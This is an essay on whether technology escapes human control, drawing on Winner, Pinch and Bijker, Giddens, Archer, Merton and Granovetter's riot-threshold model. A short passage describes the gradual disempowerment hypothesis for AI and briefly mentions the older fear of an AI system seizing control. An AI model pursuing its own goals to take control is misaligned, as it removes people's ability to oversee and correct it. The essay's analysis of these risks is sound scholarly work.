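# Individual Choices, Collective Outcomes and Lost Control over Technology and AI

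## The claim that nobody controls technology, and the reply that people build it

Autonomous technology is the idea that technology has escaped human control and now follows its own course. Writers and scientists have expressed this idea since the early nineteenth century, and by the 1970s it had become a thesis about modern society as a whole. Since the 1980s, many sociologists and historians have responded by studying particular machines and identifying the people who shaped them, including inventors, buyers, advertisers and even opponents who threw stones. Their approach, called social constructivism, holds that social groups, their interests and their interpretations shape what a technology becomes. Much of the dispute is about whether explaining how particular machines came to have their form also answers the critics of technology, who ask where technology as a whole is heading.

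### What Ellul and Winner meant

In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) used the title phrase as a general label for every view that technology is somehow out of human control. He took the notion from the French social theorist Jacques Ellul, who wrote about *la technique*. Ellul defined it as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, at a given stage of development. This definition extends well beyond machinery and would include a factory's shift system or a procedure for testing schoolchildren. Ellul held that technique was no longer bound by tradition and now developed only by its own laws, and that people lose as much autonomy as technique gains.

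The word "autonomy" comes from moral philosophy. For Immanuel Kant, a will is autonomous when it follows laws it gives itself, and heteronomous when outside laws rule it. Winner applies both terms to technology and asks which outside law ought to rule it. The answer is presumably human will, so calling technology autonomous means denying that human will governs it.

That denial can mean two things. One meaning is that machines acquire a will and turn their makers into servants. The political theorist George Kateb, whom Winner quotes, scoffed at this idea and attributed it to fear and hatred of machines. The other meaning is that machines want nothing and people still make all the decisions, but nobody intends the result. Winner quotes a good example of this from the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Nations that combined natural science with engineering grew powerful, so nations without that tradition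 had to take up the same pursuits, and modern communications and traffic completed the spread. Heisenberg concluded that the process had gone far beyond human control.

From here on, only the claim about escaped outcomes matters. An aggregate outcome is a result of many people's actions taken together, whether or not anyone intended it. An unintended consequence is a result the actors did not aim at, though they may well have foreseen it. Heisenberg's worldwide technical civilization is clearly an aggregate outcome, but that doesn't settle whether it was also unintended or whether anyone could have stopped it.

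Winner's support for Ellul was qualified. He called the idea of autonomous technology bizarre on its face and treated its popularity as a symptom that needed a diagnosis. He thought several ordinary assumptions had failed: that people know best what they themselves have made, that they keep firm control of it, and that technology is a neutral tool whose good or harm depends on the user. On the first, he argued that each specialist understands a small segment of the technical world and almost nobody can repair the rest, so a person who depends on hundreds of devices and systems understands very few of them. He also wrote about what he named "reverse adaptation". Mars Hill Audio, introducing an excerpt from the book, explains that the term refers to people adjusting their ends to suit the technical means they happen to have. This too can happen without machines having a will, since people change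 their own aims.

When Winner wrote, others had already replied that people build technology. Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, objected to talk of humanity in the grip of its weapons. "Men may be captives, but only of other men," he wrote, and he wanted analysts to identify the top decision-makers and their methods of control. Winner granted that the objection made a great deal of sense. Saying that nobody controls technology also risks excusing the people responsible. In an example Winner gave, Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Winner rejected the excuse but found it telling that European and American readers had received it so willingly.

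Critics often call Ellul and Winner technological determinists, meaning that they think technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Determinism combines the claim that inventions follow a fixed path with the claim that society adjusts once a technology arrives. Strong determinists say that people have no real alternative, while mild ones say only that technology pushes society hard in one direction and that resistance is difficult. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, by the philosopher Philip Brey, lists books by both Ellul and Winner among those that presuppose a determinist picture of technological change, which sociologists and historians have attacked as empirically inadequate. The label fits Ellul's claim that technique obeys its own laws, but it fits less well with the narrower claim that outcomes have escaped human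 control, since a process that nobody steers might still have gone many different ways.

### How Pinch and Bijker study a machine

The best-known constructivist method comes from *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, by the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984). They criticize histories that arrange a successful product's ancestors so that each model seems to lead to the next and the failures look like amusing detours. They propose treating development as alternating variation and selection. Several designs compete, some survive, and the historian has to explain why those designs survived without assuming that they were bound to.

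The explanation begins with relevant social groups, each of which is a set of people, organized or not, who attach the same meaning to the artefact. These groups include opponents as well as makers and users. For the bicycle, Pinch and Bijker include the "anti-cyclists", who jeered at riders, threw stones and thrust sticks into the wheels. Something counts as a problem only if some group has it, so the historian then asks what problems each group has with the artefact and which solutions people put forward for each problem.

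Different groups may see different things in the same object, which Pinch and Bijker call interpretative flexibility (later writers often say "interpretive"). The term covers how people design the object as well as what they think of it, because groups that see different problems push the design in different directions. There is therefore no single best design to discover.

The argument ends in closure, when the groups stop seeing a problem and the artefact settles into a form that everyone takes for granted. The problem need not have been solved technically. Pinch and Bijker cite an advertisement that promised "almost absolute safety" on the Facile, a somewhat lower version of the high-wheeled bicycle, although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. They call this rhetorical closure. A different mechanism, closure by redefinition of the problem, decided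 the fate of the air tyre.

### The bicycle

In the 1870s and 1880s the standard machine was the Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing, with a very large front wheel and a small one behind. Its riders were mostly young men with money and nerve, who rode for sport. They wanted speed, and the mechanics of the machine told them how to get it. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a rider pedalling at a given rate travelled at a speed proportional to the wheel's radius:

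speed = rate of turning × radius

One turn of the pedals moves a rider about ten and a half feet on a 40-inch wheel and nearly fifteen feet on a 56-inch wheel. Makers who built for sportsmen therefore made the front wheel bigger. The Rudge Ordinary of 1892, one of the last of its kind, had a 56-inch wheel.

Women and older men saw the same high-wheeler as dangerous. The rider sat almost directly over the centre of the big wheel, and a brick in the road could pitch him over the handlebars. Designers who tried to reduce this danger lowered the front wheel, moved the saddle back or put the small wheel in front. Their designs included the Xtraordinary of 1878 and Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879, which had a fairly low front wheel and a chain to the rear one. Pinch and Bijker conclude that the high-wheeler was two machines, a "macho machine" that led to still higher wheels and an unsafe machine that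 led to lower ones.

The history of women's cycling illustrates two common sociological terms, agency and structure. Agency is a person's or group's capacity to act, and to have acted otherwise. Structure is the set of rules, resources and positions that enable and limit what people can do. In the 1880s, respectable people accepted women riding tricycles but disapproved of their riding bicycles. In 1885 a magazine's advice columnist told a young lady that cycling was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to reach church on Sunday. That convention is structure, and so is the money that a sportsman needed for his machine. The young lady still had agency, since she could ride anyway or write to the magazine. Manufacturers also had agency, and they saw a market. By 1890 a reviewer at the annual Stanley cycle show was remarking on how many machines the makers had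 adapted for ladies. The conflict over skirts and trousers had several possible solutions, including changing the bicycle and changing what people thought of women in trousers.

A conventional history dates the invention of the safety bicycle to 1884. Pinch and Bijker treat it as a process that took nineteen years, from 1879 to 1898. At the start people saw a jumble of bicycles and tricycles, and Lawson's Bicyclette, which looks in hindsight like the direct ancestor of the modern bicycle, failed commercially. By the end "safety bicycle" was understood, without explanation, to mean a bicycle with low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

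John Dunlop and his supporters offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration, which troubled people on small-wheeled machines. Sporting cyclists on high wheels did not suffer from vibration, so they had no use for it. The public thought the tyre ridiculous, and messenger boys laughed at the fat "sausage" in the street. Most engineers disliked it too. One reviewer expected it to lose air, slip sideways on muddy roads and spoil the look of the cycle, and he thought the ugliness alone would keep it out of general use. Makers also sold springs in the frame, saddle and steering-bar as cures for vibration, and some were still marketing sprung frames in 1896.

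Then somebody put air tyres on a racing bicycle. The crowd laughed when it came onto the track, but stopped when it beat every other bicycle. Handicappers soon had to give riders on high wheels a large head start against low-wheelers with air tyres, and after a short time no serious racer competed on anything else. Sportsmen and the public had accepted the air tyre without ever agreeing that vibration was a problem worth solving. In Pinch and Bijker's terms, the meaning of the tyre had shifted from an anti-vibration device to a way to go as fast as possible. They do not explain how the engineers came to accept it.

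An obvious objection is that the air tyre won because it was faster, which is a physical fact that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Pinch and Bijker answer that there was nothing natural or logically necessary about judging the tyre by its speed on a race track. People could have cared more about comfort or safety, and a smooth track is a poor guide to speed on an ordinary road. This is a reasonable answer, but the track result still did much to persuade people. Brey distinguishes strong constructivists, among whom he includes Pinch and Bijker, from mild ones. Strong constructivists refuse to explain a technology's success by its real properties, while mild constructivists accept such properties as part of the explanation and study how social factors shape them. Both positions leave room for choice in design, which is all the argument about control needs from the bicycle example.

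The case has a limit, which the 1984 paper acknowledges. The paper only sketches a further stage of the programme, which would connect the content of a technology to the wider social and political setting. Winner later criticised constructivism partly for neglecting such wider forces.

### The same dispute about AI

The recent hypothesis of gradual disempowerment makes a similar claim about artificial intelligence, that outcomes can escape human control. It holds that people could slowly and lastingly lose influence over society as AI replaces their participation, without a coordinated takeover. This differs from the older, more familiar fear that a powerful system will pursue its own goals and seize control. A firm might replace some of its staff with AI because the work gets cheaper, a ministry might do the same to shorten queues, and people might turn to AI for advice and entertainment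 because they like it. Employers and governments have had to pay attention to people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. If that need shrinks, ordinary people's influence may shrink with it, though nobody decided that it should. As with Ellul's claim, it is easy to reply that people build and buy these systems and could do otherwise.

### The inference

Set out in steps, the reply runs as follows.

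1. People's choices shape each technology.
2. Technological change consists of such technologies.
3. So people control technological change.

Constructivists rarely state the argument so baldly, but versions of it are easy to find. Brey observes that strong constructivism seems to imply that every event is "socially determined, and therefore within social control". He adds that Bijker, in later work, allowed that people are not always fully in control of what they have constructed. Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher whom Brey discusses, used constructivist studies to argue that technology is subject to conscious social control, but that its development would come under democratic control only if more social groups took part in technical decisions.

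The evidence for step 1 is substantial. By Brey's count, the approach had produced dozens of books and hundreds of articles within little more than a decade, most of them case studies like the one on the bicycle. Step 2 is true if "technological change" means a list of inventions. Heisenberg would have wanted the term to include how inventions spread and what they do to the countries that adopt them, which studies of design cover less.

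Step 3 does not follow from the other two. It replaces "shape" with "control", and it moves from each technology to technological change as a whole. The argument needs a further premise, such as that people control a process as a whole when their choices shape every part of it.

Every racer who gave up the high-wheeler chose to do so, and any of them could have kept it and lost. But no single racer could have prevented the sport as a whole from switching to air tyres, and Dunlop had not intended that, because he was trying to stop vibration. Race organizers might perhaps have banned the tyre, or the riders might have agreed among themselves not to use it. The premise holds if those possibilities amount to control, but if control requires that a person or body was actually in a position to decide the matter and to reverse the decision, we need to know more about the organizers before accepting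 it.

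## How structuration theory links individual action to social structure

Structuration theory is the British sociologist Anthony Giddens's account of how people's actions and the structure of their society produce each other. It partly supports both sides of the dispute about technology, because it holds that people can nearly always act differently than they do, but that the results of their actions regularly escape their control. A cyclist who entered a race in 1890 found rules, prizes and handicaps already in place, but these lasted only as long as people kept racing by them.

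Giddens (1984), in *The Constitution of Society*, set out the theory in opposition to two older traditions. Functionalists and structuralists gave priority to the social whole and paid little attention to people's own reasons. Interpretative sociologists started from meaning and experience and said little about constraint. Giddens proposed starting from social practices, the things people do repeatedly in recognizably the same way, such as queueing or clocking in at a factory.

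### Agency without intention

Giddens defines agency as a capability and does not require intention. For him, a person is the agent of an event if they could have acted differently at any stage and the event would then not have happened. Many philosophers instead hold that an event counts as someone's action only if the person meant to do it under some description. On their view, a submarine officer who sinks the *Bismarck* by pulling the wrong lever while trying to change course has acted, because he did at least mean to pull a lever.

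He illustrates the difference with a practical joke in which the joker balances a coffee cup so that whoever lifts it will probably spill it. The victim is the one who spills the coffee, although only the joker wanted it spilled.

Giddens uses a second example to show how much of what follows from an action counts as something the person did. Someone comes home and switches on a light, which alerts a prowler, who runs off, is arrested and spends a year in gaol. Giddens counts switching on the light as something the person did, and probably alerting the prowler too. He does not count the arrest or the prison sentence, because they depended on too many other things. He adds that in most of life a person's control extends no further than the immediate setting of the action. This is an important concession to the view that people can lose control of the outcomes they help produce, and Giddens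 makes it while still defining agency.

Agency in this sense requires only enough power to make some difference to the course of events, and anyone who loses that power entirely is no longer an agent. People who say they "have no choice" usually still have that power. Taking a badly paid job to avoid hunger is an action, unlike blinking when a hand moves near one's eyes, which is only a reaction. Blunden (2016), in *Anthony Giddens on Structuration*, explains that actions like taking the job can still look inevitable because people have few options and, if they are rational, take the one that makes sense. An observer who knows the options can often predict the action without supposing that any force pushed the person into it.

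Giddens also insists that people know a great deal about what they are doing. Most of this knowledge is what he calls practical consciousness, which people can use without being able to put it into words. For example, native English speakers rarely misplace "the" but usually cannot state the rule. This knowledge is limited because some motives are unconscious, and because people act under conditions they do not recognize and bring about consequences they do not intend.

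### Rules, resources and the duality of structure

Sociologists often picture social structure as something like the girders of a building, which stand outside people and hold them in place. Giddens defines it instead as rules and resources. By a rule he means chiefly a procedure for carrying on, and he borrows his model from a number game in Wittgenstein. One person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, and another works out how to continue. The formula for the *n*th number is

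aₙ = n² + n − 1

so the next number is 29. Understanding the series consists in being able to go on with it, which a player may manage without ever stating the formula. Giddens thinks that most social rules work in this way. They include the unwritten procedures by which people take turns in a conversation, and he suspects that such small procedures do more to shape social life than many laws do.

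Rules give actions their meaning and also carry penalties. The rule that workers must clock in at eight exposes latecomers to punishment and is also part of what makes the workplace an industrial bureaucracy. Giddens distinguishes authoritative resources, which come from coordinating what other people do, from allocative resources, which come from controlling material things. A race organizer who sets the handicaps and owns the track has both kinds.

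For Giddens, a social system consists of regular relations between people and exists in particular places and times, whereas structure exists only in people's memory of how to do things and in the moments when they do them. This leads to his central idea, the duality of structure, which holds that the structural properties of a social system are "both medium and outcome of the practices they recursively organize". "Recursively" means that people draw on the rules each time they carry out a practice, and also help to maintain them.

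Giddens's clearest example of how action and structure are linked is speaking a language. A woman who asks for directions in correct English relies on English grammar to be understood. By speaking correctly, she also makes a tiny contribution to keeping that grammar in use, although she only intends to ask the way. The grammar limits what she can say, but without it she could not ask at all, which is why Giddens describes structure as both constraining and enabling.

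Giddens points out that the example is too simple in one respect. English speakers share nearly all of their rules, and one speaker has about as much effect on the language as another. But members of a society occupy different positions, and the effect of their habits on it depends on their position. If one customer stops using a bank, little changes, but if the bank stops lending in a district, the district may decline. So although everyone helps to reproduce a society, we can't infer from this how much influence each person has over it.

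### Unintended consequences and the feedback loop

The consequences of people's actions often shape the circumstances in which they and others act later. Suppose a town's buses run rarely, and a commuter buys a car to get to work on time. Many others do the same, fare revenue falls, and the bus company cuts the timetable. Newcomers then find a worse service and have a stronger reason to buy a car. None of the drivers intended to weaken the bus service, and few would recognize that they helped cause the cuts. In Giddens's terms, an unintended consequence of their actions has become an unacknowledged condition of later action.

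Giddens argues that to explain such a loop, a researcher needs to know only why people keep up their regular activities and what follows from them. He rejects explaining a practice by society's need for it, as functionalists commonly do. The American sociologist Robert Merton had suggested that an apparently irrational ceremony makes sense once we see that it brings a scattered group together and strengthens the group's identity. Giddens replies that even if the group could not survive without the ceremony, this does not explain why anyone holds it. Similarly, anyone who claims that modern economies need constant innovation still has to show who innovates and why.

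Giddens separates three settings in which researchers study unintended consequences. In the first, one event sets off a chain of others, as when the prowler goes to gaol because someone flips a light switch. Researchers ask what would have happened otherwise. Examples include Max Weber's discussions of the Battle of Marathon and of the shot that killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand at Sarajevo. In the second, many separate acts combine into a pattern. Giddens uses the example of 5-pence and 10-pence coins on a chessboard, which stand for households from two ethnic groups. No household is hostile to the other group, but none wants to live in a local minority, so each coin moves until at least half of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up sharply segregated, a result that Giddens calls "everyone's doing and no one's". The third setting, which he considers the most important, is the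 loop in which routine activities have regular side effects that help to keep the routines going.

These cases differ in what it would have taken to prevent the outcome. If the gunman at Sarajevo had missed, one person's action would have changed a great deal, though he could not have known how much. On the chessboard, one household that stays put makes almost no difference. One person who breaks from a loop of routines also makes almost no difference, but the loop lasts long enough that people have a chance to notice it and do something about it.

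Giddens allows for this last possibility. Some loops run without anyone watching them, much as a body regulates its temperature. In others, "strategically placed" actors gather information about the whole system and try to preserve or change it. A transport authority that counts passengers and subsidizes the buses would be one example. Since people can learn how a loop works, Giddens says that what merely "happens" to them at first may become something they can "make happen" later. This is the closest his theory comes to collective control, but he is cautious about how far it reaches. "Human history is created by intentional activities but is not an intended project", he writes, adding that it persistently eludes people's attempts to direct it.

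Blunden, a sympathetic critic who draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, argues that Giddens says a lot about how routines continue but very little about how they begin, or how people change them while supposedly depending on them for their sense of security. Blunden suggests that people mostly learn institutional routines consciously and with some effort, and later perform them without attention. When something goes wrong, as when a clerk offends a customer, the clerk becomes conscious of the routine again and can alter it. This plausibly explains how one person revises a habit, but it is less helpful in the bus timetable example, because nothing goes noticeably wrong for the commuter who has just bought a car.

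### The dialectic of control

Giddens uses "control" mainly for a relation between people, in which some actors or groups can influence the circumstances in which others act. His "dialectic of control" is the claim that this influence never runs entirely in one direction. When subordinates depend on a superior, the relation also gives them some resources for influencing the superior. For example, factory workers can slow down, and an office clerk may be the only person who knows where the files are.

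This claim is compatible with extreme inequality, because Giddens says that the use subordinates can make of their resources differs very substantially from one social setting to another. Mutual influence between people also does not give any of them control of an aggregate outcome. The managers and workers of a firm may bargain successfully with each other for years, and the firm may still be ruined by a fall in demand that neither group can affect.

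Subordinates also have resources largely because the superior needs something from them. In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), for example, Giddens argues that nearly every modern state calls itself democratic and has some procedure for involving its citizens because its rulers have found that they cannot govern effectively without the population's active acquiescence. The dialectic of control does not guarantee that rulers will keep needing this acquiescence, and under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis they may not.

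### The runaway engine

*The Consequences of Modernity* also contains Giddens's best-known image of lost control, which compares modern society to a juggernaut, a hugely powerful engine that threatens to run away. He writes that "we can drive [it] to some extent", meaning human beings collectively. It sometimes seems to keep to a steady path and sometimes veers in directions nobody can foresee. The ride can be exhilarating, but he writes that people will never completely control its path or pace as long as modern institutions last.

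He offers this image in place of two older ones. Weber described modern life as a steel-hard cage of bureaucratic routine, which Giddens thinks exaggerates the rigidity of large organizations. Marx saw modernity as a monster that people could tame, because he thought they could always bring what they had created under their control. This is almost exactly the inference from "people build technology" to "people control it". Giddens does not accept that inference, although he thinks more highly of human agency than most sociologists do.

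Giddens sees several obstacles to control. Large technical and social systems may have design faults. Power is very unequal, so humanity cannot simply form a common purpose, and more knowledge does not settle disagreements about values. The earlier book adds that people act on theories about society, and so change the society that the theories described. Giddens also thinks that central direction has a practical limit, because a modern economy depends on a constant stream of detailed signals between people on the spot, which no central authority can replace. However, free markets produce great differences in people's life chances, so he does not recommend leaving the economy to run itself.

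Giddens wants people to keep trying to steer modernity. Reducing the largest dangers, such as nuclear war, is in everyone's interest, and he thinks coordinated global political action is both possible and necessary. He even suggests that the thought "there's nothing that I as an individual can do" is a psychological prop that helps people live with frightening risks. Some readers have taken him to be gloomier. *Analyzing Modernity*, a university teaching page, reports that he uses the juggernaut to convey that modernity is out of control, though he wrote that we can steer it "to some extent".

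The two books agree on the main point. Giddens had already written in 1984 that people act with knowledge and could act otherwise, that their control is mostly local, and that history as a whole escapes their direction. The 1990 image of an engine that "crushes those who resist it" restates this on a larger scale, but it fits poorly with the warning against reification in *The Constitution of Society*. By reification Giddens means talking about the products of human action as if they were facts of nature, and the engine sounds very much like a reified society. He seems to have noticed the difficulty, because he soon says that the image fails. Modernity, he says, has no integrated machinery and no single path, only many influences that pull against each other.

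The word "we" raises a more serious difficulty. The agent in the 1984 book is usually one person, whose ability to act otherwise is easy to show. But the driver of the engine is humanity as a whole, which has no obvious way of deciding where to go. Giddens discusses corporations, governments and social movements as possible contributors to steering, but he concedes that their interests often diverge.

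### Archer's objection

The English sociologist Margaret Archer spent much of her career arguing that Giddens had joined structure and agency too closely. Archer (1995) presents her alternative, the morphogenetic approach, as a way of studying the interplay between them without reducing one to the other. ("Morphogenesis" means the making or changing of a form.) Scambler's *Sketches From a Sociologist's Career* lists three mistakes she rejected: downward, upward and central conflation. Downward conflation treats people as products of structure, and upward conflation treats structure as no more than what people do. She accused Giddens of central conflation, because if structure exists only in people's practices and memories, a researcher cannot separate structure from agency and ask how strongly each influenced the other in a given case.

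Archer separates structure and action by time. Her cycle begins with conditions that people inherit from earlier action. They then interact under those conditions, with differing interests and means. Their interaction either reproduces or transforms the conditions, which later people then inherit. *Margaret Archer's Final Book* (Carrigan, 2024), which marks the launch of her last work, reproduces an endorsement that describes morphogenesis as change that generates further change without moving in one predefined direction.

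She illustrates the approach with literacy. The example is a campaign of the kind that Fidel Castro's government ran in Cuba after the revolution, on the principle that each person who can read teaches one who cannot. In the simplest version, everyone who can read teaches one other person in each round, so the literate share of the population doubles:

share after *k* rounds = starting share × 2ᵏ (up to 100 per cent)

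When the literate share of a population doubles with each round of teaching, a country that starts at 5 per cent passes through 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent and needs five rounds to reach everybody. A country that starts at 40 per cent needs two. The teachers may be equally willing and skilled in both countries. The difference comes entirely from the starting share, which earlier governments, churches, parents and schools produced. People alive today did not choose that share and cannot alter where they started, though they can change the literacy rate over time.

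Archer adds that people may have to live with an institution or a technology made entirely by people before them, which the language example tends to hide. If earlier generations built a town around the car, its present inhabitants are free to vote for tramways, but the town's existing layout largely determines how long the tramways will take to build and what they will cost.

Her supporters go further and claim that social structure is emergent, meaning that the whole has properties and effects that its members do not have. *Structure, Agency and the Internal Conversation*, an essay sympathetic to Archer, calls the rejection of emergence the major flaw in structuration theory. It grants that Giddens allows for important unintended consequences, but objects that his account of what exists in society excludes emergent structures.

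A defender of Giddens can answer the literacy example from Giddens's own text. Giddens borrows Marx's remark that human beings make history in circumstances they have not chosen, and he says that the structured properties of social systems extend beyond any individual's control. He can therefore accept that the literacy rate came first and that it slows the campaign. He denies only that structure exists apart from people's practices. Rob Stones, who revised the theory in *Structuration Theory* (2005), moved closer to Archer's position by including external structures that exist independently of the person a researcher is studying.

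More recent work mostly sides with neither Giddens nor Archer. *Morphogenesis in Complex Adaptive Sociocultural Systems* (2026) accepts that separating structures from actors is sometimes useful for analysis, and notes that Giddens occasionally does so himself. But it argues that Archer in practice makes the separation more substantial than is defensible, and it prefers the older systems theory of Walter Buckley, from whom she took the word "morphogenesis", to either of their theories. *Between Scylla and Charybdis* interprets each theorist in light of the other and concludes that Archer's theory needs some of Giddens's proposals to avoid too inward a picture of the person.

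Another defence of structuration theory limits it to the conditions that suit it. Mutch, who favours Archer, quotes the management scholar Richard Whittington, who says the theory "has real purchase where circumstances are plural and fluid" and where firms have oligopolistic powers. A firm with few rivals can do things in more than one way. The suggestion is sensible, but it implies that the theory explains less about firms under close competition, whose managers may be able to act otherwise only by going bankrupt.

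Archer and Giddens disagree about what kind of thing structure is, but both think that people inherit conditions they did not choose and can pass on others that nobody intended. Their disagreement therefore matters little for the question of control.

### Technology in use

Giddens wrote little about machines, but the management scholar Wanda Orlikowski applied his theory to them in *The Duality of Technology* (1992). She argued that people make a technology and other people then work with it. Designers build certain rules and resources into it. For example, a payments program that requires a manager's password makes the manager's authority part of everyone's daily work. Employees help maintain that authority when they use the program as its designers intended, and may weaken it when they find a way around the password requirement.

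Orlikowski's main case was a software consulting firm, which she called Beta, that had built tools to make its own consultants more productive. By using the tools to get their projects done, the consultants also reinforced the firm's standard methods, just as speakers reinforce the grammar of a language by using it. She observed that users are often unaware of this effect.

Orlikowski took the idea of interpretative flexibility from Pinch and Bijker and extended it from design to use. In their account of the bicycle, flexibility ends with closure, but she argued that some remains for as long as people use a technology, since they can modify it, ignore parts of it or use it in unexpected ways. She thought that people overlook this because design and use usually happen at different times and in different places, so the technology reaches users as a finished object and looks more fixed than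 it is.

Her study therefore strengthens the case that choices shape technology, because users keep making such choices after the technology leaves its makers. It adds less to the case that individuals control the outcome. A consultant who works round a program changes her own working day, but she changes the firm's methods only if enough colleagues do the same and the firm allows it. She has hardly any effect on what other firms expect of their staff.

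The argument from "people build technology" to "people control it" needed the premise that people control a whole process when their choices shape every part of it. Giddens gives unusually good reasons to think that choices do shape every part, including the routine parts that seem to run by themselves, but he rejects the premise. He does not provide a test for when a group can steer a process. A historian of cycling who applied his theory would look to the race organizers, who had authority over the riders and could see the sport as a whole, but could not use it to determine whether a ban on air tyres would have held once riders and spectators had seen how fast the new machines were.

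## How separate choices produce outcomes nobody chose

The idea that separate actions can add up to a result nobody chose is older than sociology. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble on institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". He gave the example of the first man to claim a field and leave it to his heirs, who did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law. His second example was the first man to follow a leader, who did not see that he was setting an example of permanent subordination, which greedy men would use as a pretext for taking his property. The economist Friedrich Hayek later borrowed Ferguson's phrase to defend unplanned order, although the order in Ferguson's second example harmed the man who helped to start it.

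Ferguson thought designs fail because people pursue nearby advantages without seeing where these lead, and because anyone who makes plans for other people runs into the plans those people have made for themselves. He therefore distrusted stories about founders such as Romulus and Lycurgus, who in his view only took a leading part among people already inclined towards the same institutions. He overstated the point when he claimed, as late as the 1782 edition, that nobody ever forms a constitution by agreement, since a convention in Philadelphia drafted one in 1787.

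In *Engels to J. Bloch*, a letter of September 1890, Karl Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels compared history to a parallelogram of forces. If one person pulls a boat east with a force of 3 and another pulls it north with a force of 4, the combined pull is √(3² + 4²) = 5, in a direction neither chose. Engels wrote that in history everyone obstructs what everyone else wants, and the result is something no one willed. But he warned Bloch not to conclude that individual wills count for nothing, because each contributes to the result, just as the boat would head straight north if the person pulling east let go.

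Engels thus accepted that people make history but do not get the history they want. His picture does not support his further claim that economic conditions are ultimately decisive. He also treats each person's contribution as a fixed quantity that can be added to the others, but what one person does often depends on how many others are already doing it.

Robert Merton's 1936 paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* gives five reasons why people so often fail to foresee what their actions will bring about. People may be ignorant, sometimes because finding out more would take more time and effort than it is worth. They may make an error, such as assuming that a method that worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they never consider later ones, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Their basic values may require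 an action regardless of its consequences. Here Merton drew on Max Weber's account of Protestants whose hard work and thrift made them rich, and whose wealth then undermined their thrift. Finally, a public prediction may change the behaviour it describes. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer, and Merton thought this prediction had helped spur them to organize, which slowed the trend.

Merton's list is about results that people fail to anticipate, so it cannot explain why people sometimes produce a result they all see coming.

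### Unintended, unforeseen, unwanted, unavoidable

When thousands of families set off for the coast on the first Friday of the school holidays, the motorway jams. No driver intends the jam, but it is foreseen, since radio stations have warned of it all week. The drivers don't want it, though the owner of a roadside café might. It is unavoidable for any single driver, who could not prevent it by staying at home, but a toll that varied with the hour might have prevented it.

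People often confuse these four properties. Whether an outcome is intended depends on people's aims, and whether it is foreseen depends on their beliefs. Whether it is unwanted depends on whose preferences we consider and which alternative they compare it with. Whether it is unavoidable depends on what would have happened if people had acted differently, so we have to say which people, and whether they would have acted alone or together.

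Many outcomes have only some of these properties. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1971) pointed out that when a short man marries a tall woman, they slightly alter the genetic mix of the population without meaning to, and nobody minds. Savers can help to cause a depression, which they do not intend and mostly do not foresee, and nearly everyone would prefer a different result. Merton warned against assuming that unforeseen consequences must be undesirable.

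People who call an outcome "nobody's choice" have usually shown only that it was unintended. To support the claim that technology has escaped control, they would also need to establish whether anyone could have avoided the outcome, which requires knowing how it came about.

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made a general demand of this kind in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) and other works. He wanted social scientists to name a mechanism, meaning the causal steps by which people with certain beliefs and desires, in a certain situation, produce the result. Like Giddens, he objected to functional explanation, especially the Marxist habit of explaining an institution by its benefits to the capitalist class. Elster accepted such an explanation only if the benefits kept the institution going through a causal feedback loop of the kind Giddens described, and he thought social scientists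 hardly ever showed that one existed.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that people can have good evidence for a functional explanation before they know the mechanism, as naturalists before Darwin did for the useful traits of animals. Cohen may well be right about explanation in general, but anyone who wants to change an outcome needs to know the mechanism, because it determines whose actions would have to change.

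### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) described 100 people in a square where a riot may start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. People have thresholds partly because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter in a large riot than in a small one. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, and someone with a threshold of 90 will join only once at least 90 others are rioting.

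Suppose 100 people each have a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but the riot ends there because everyone else needs at least two others to be rioting before they join.

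The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing a crowd of radicals in the first square and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. Both reports would be wrong about the people, because the two crowds are almost the same.

The general rule is short. Write *r*(*t*) for the share of the crowd rioting at time *t*, and *F*(*x*) for the share of people whose threshold is *x* or less. Then

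r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the first crowd, when 60 people are rioting, 61 people have a threshold of 60 or less, so one more joins, and the same is true at every stage until everyone has joined. In the second crowd, when one person is rioting, only one person has a threshold of 1 or less, and the growth stops there.

The jump also occurs when thresholds are less neatly arranged. Granovetter tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When they were bunched closely around the average, almost nobody rioted. As he increased the standard deviation, a measure of spread, to about 12.2, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just beyond that point, nearly all 100 people rioted.

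These results assume that everybody can see the whole crowd, counts everyone in it equally and keeps the same threshold throughout. A person who gives friends more weight than strangers may decide differently. Suppose 48 of 100 people are rioting. A man with a threshold of 50 per cent stays out if he counts everyone equally. But if 20 of the 100 are his friends, 15 of them are rioting, and he counts each friend twice, he gets 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins.

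Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. Suppose 1 per cent of a city's people have each threshold from 0 to 99 per cent, and random crowds of 100 gather on different nights. About 37 per cent of the crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0. About another 14 per cent will contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1 per cent. So on just over half of the nights there will be at most one rioter, even though the city's population stays the same.

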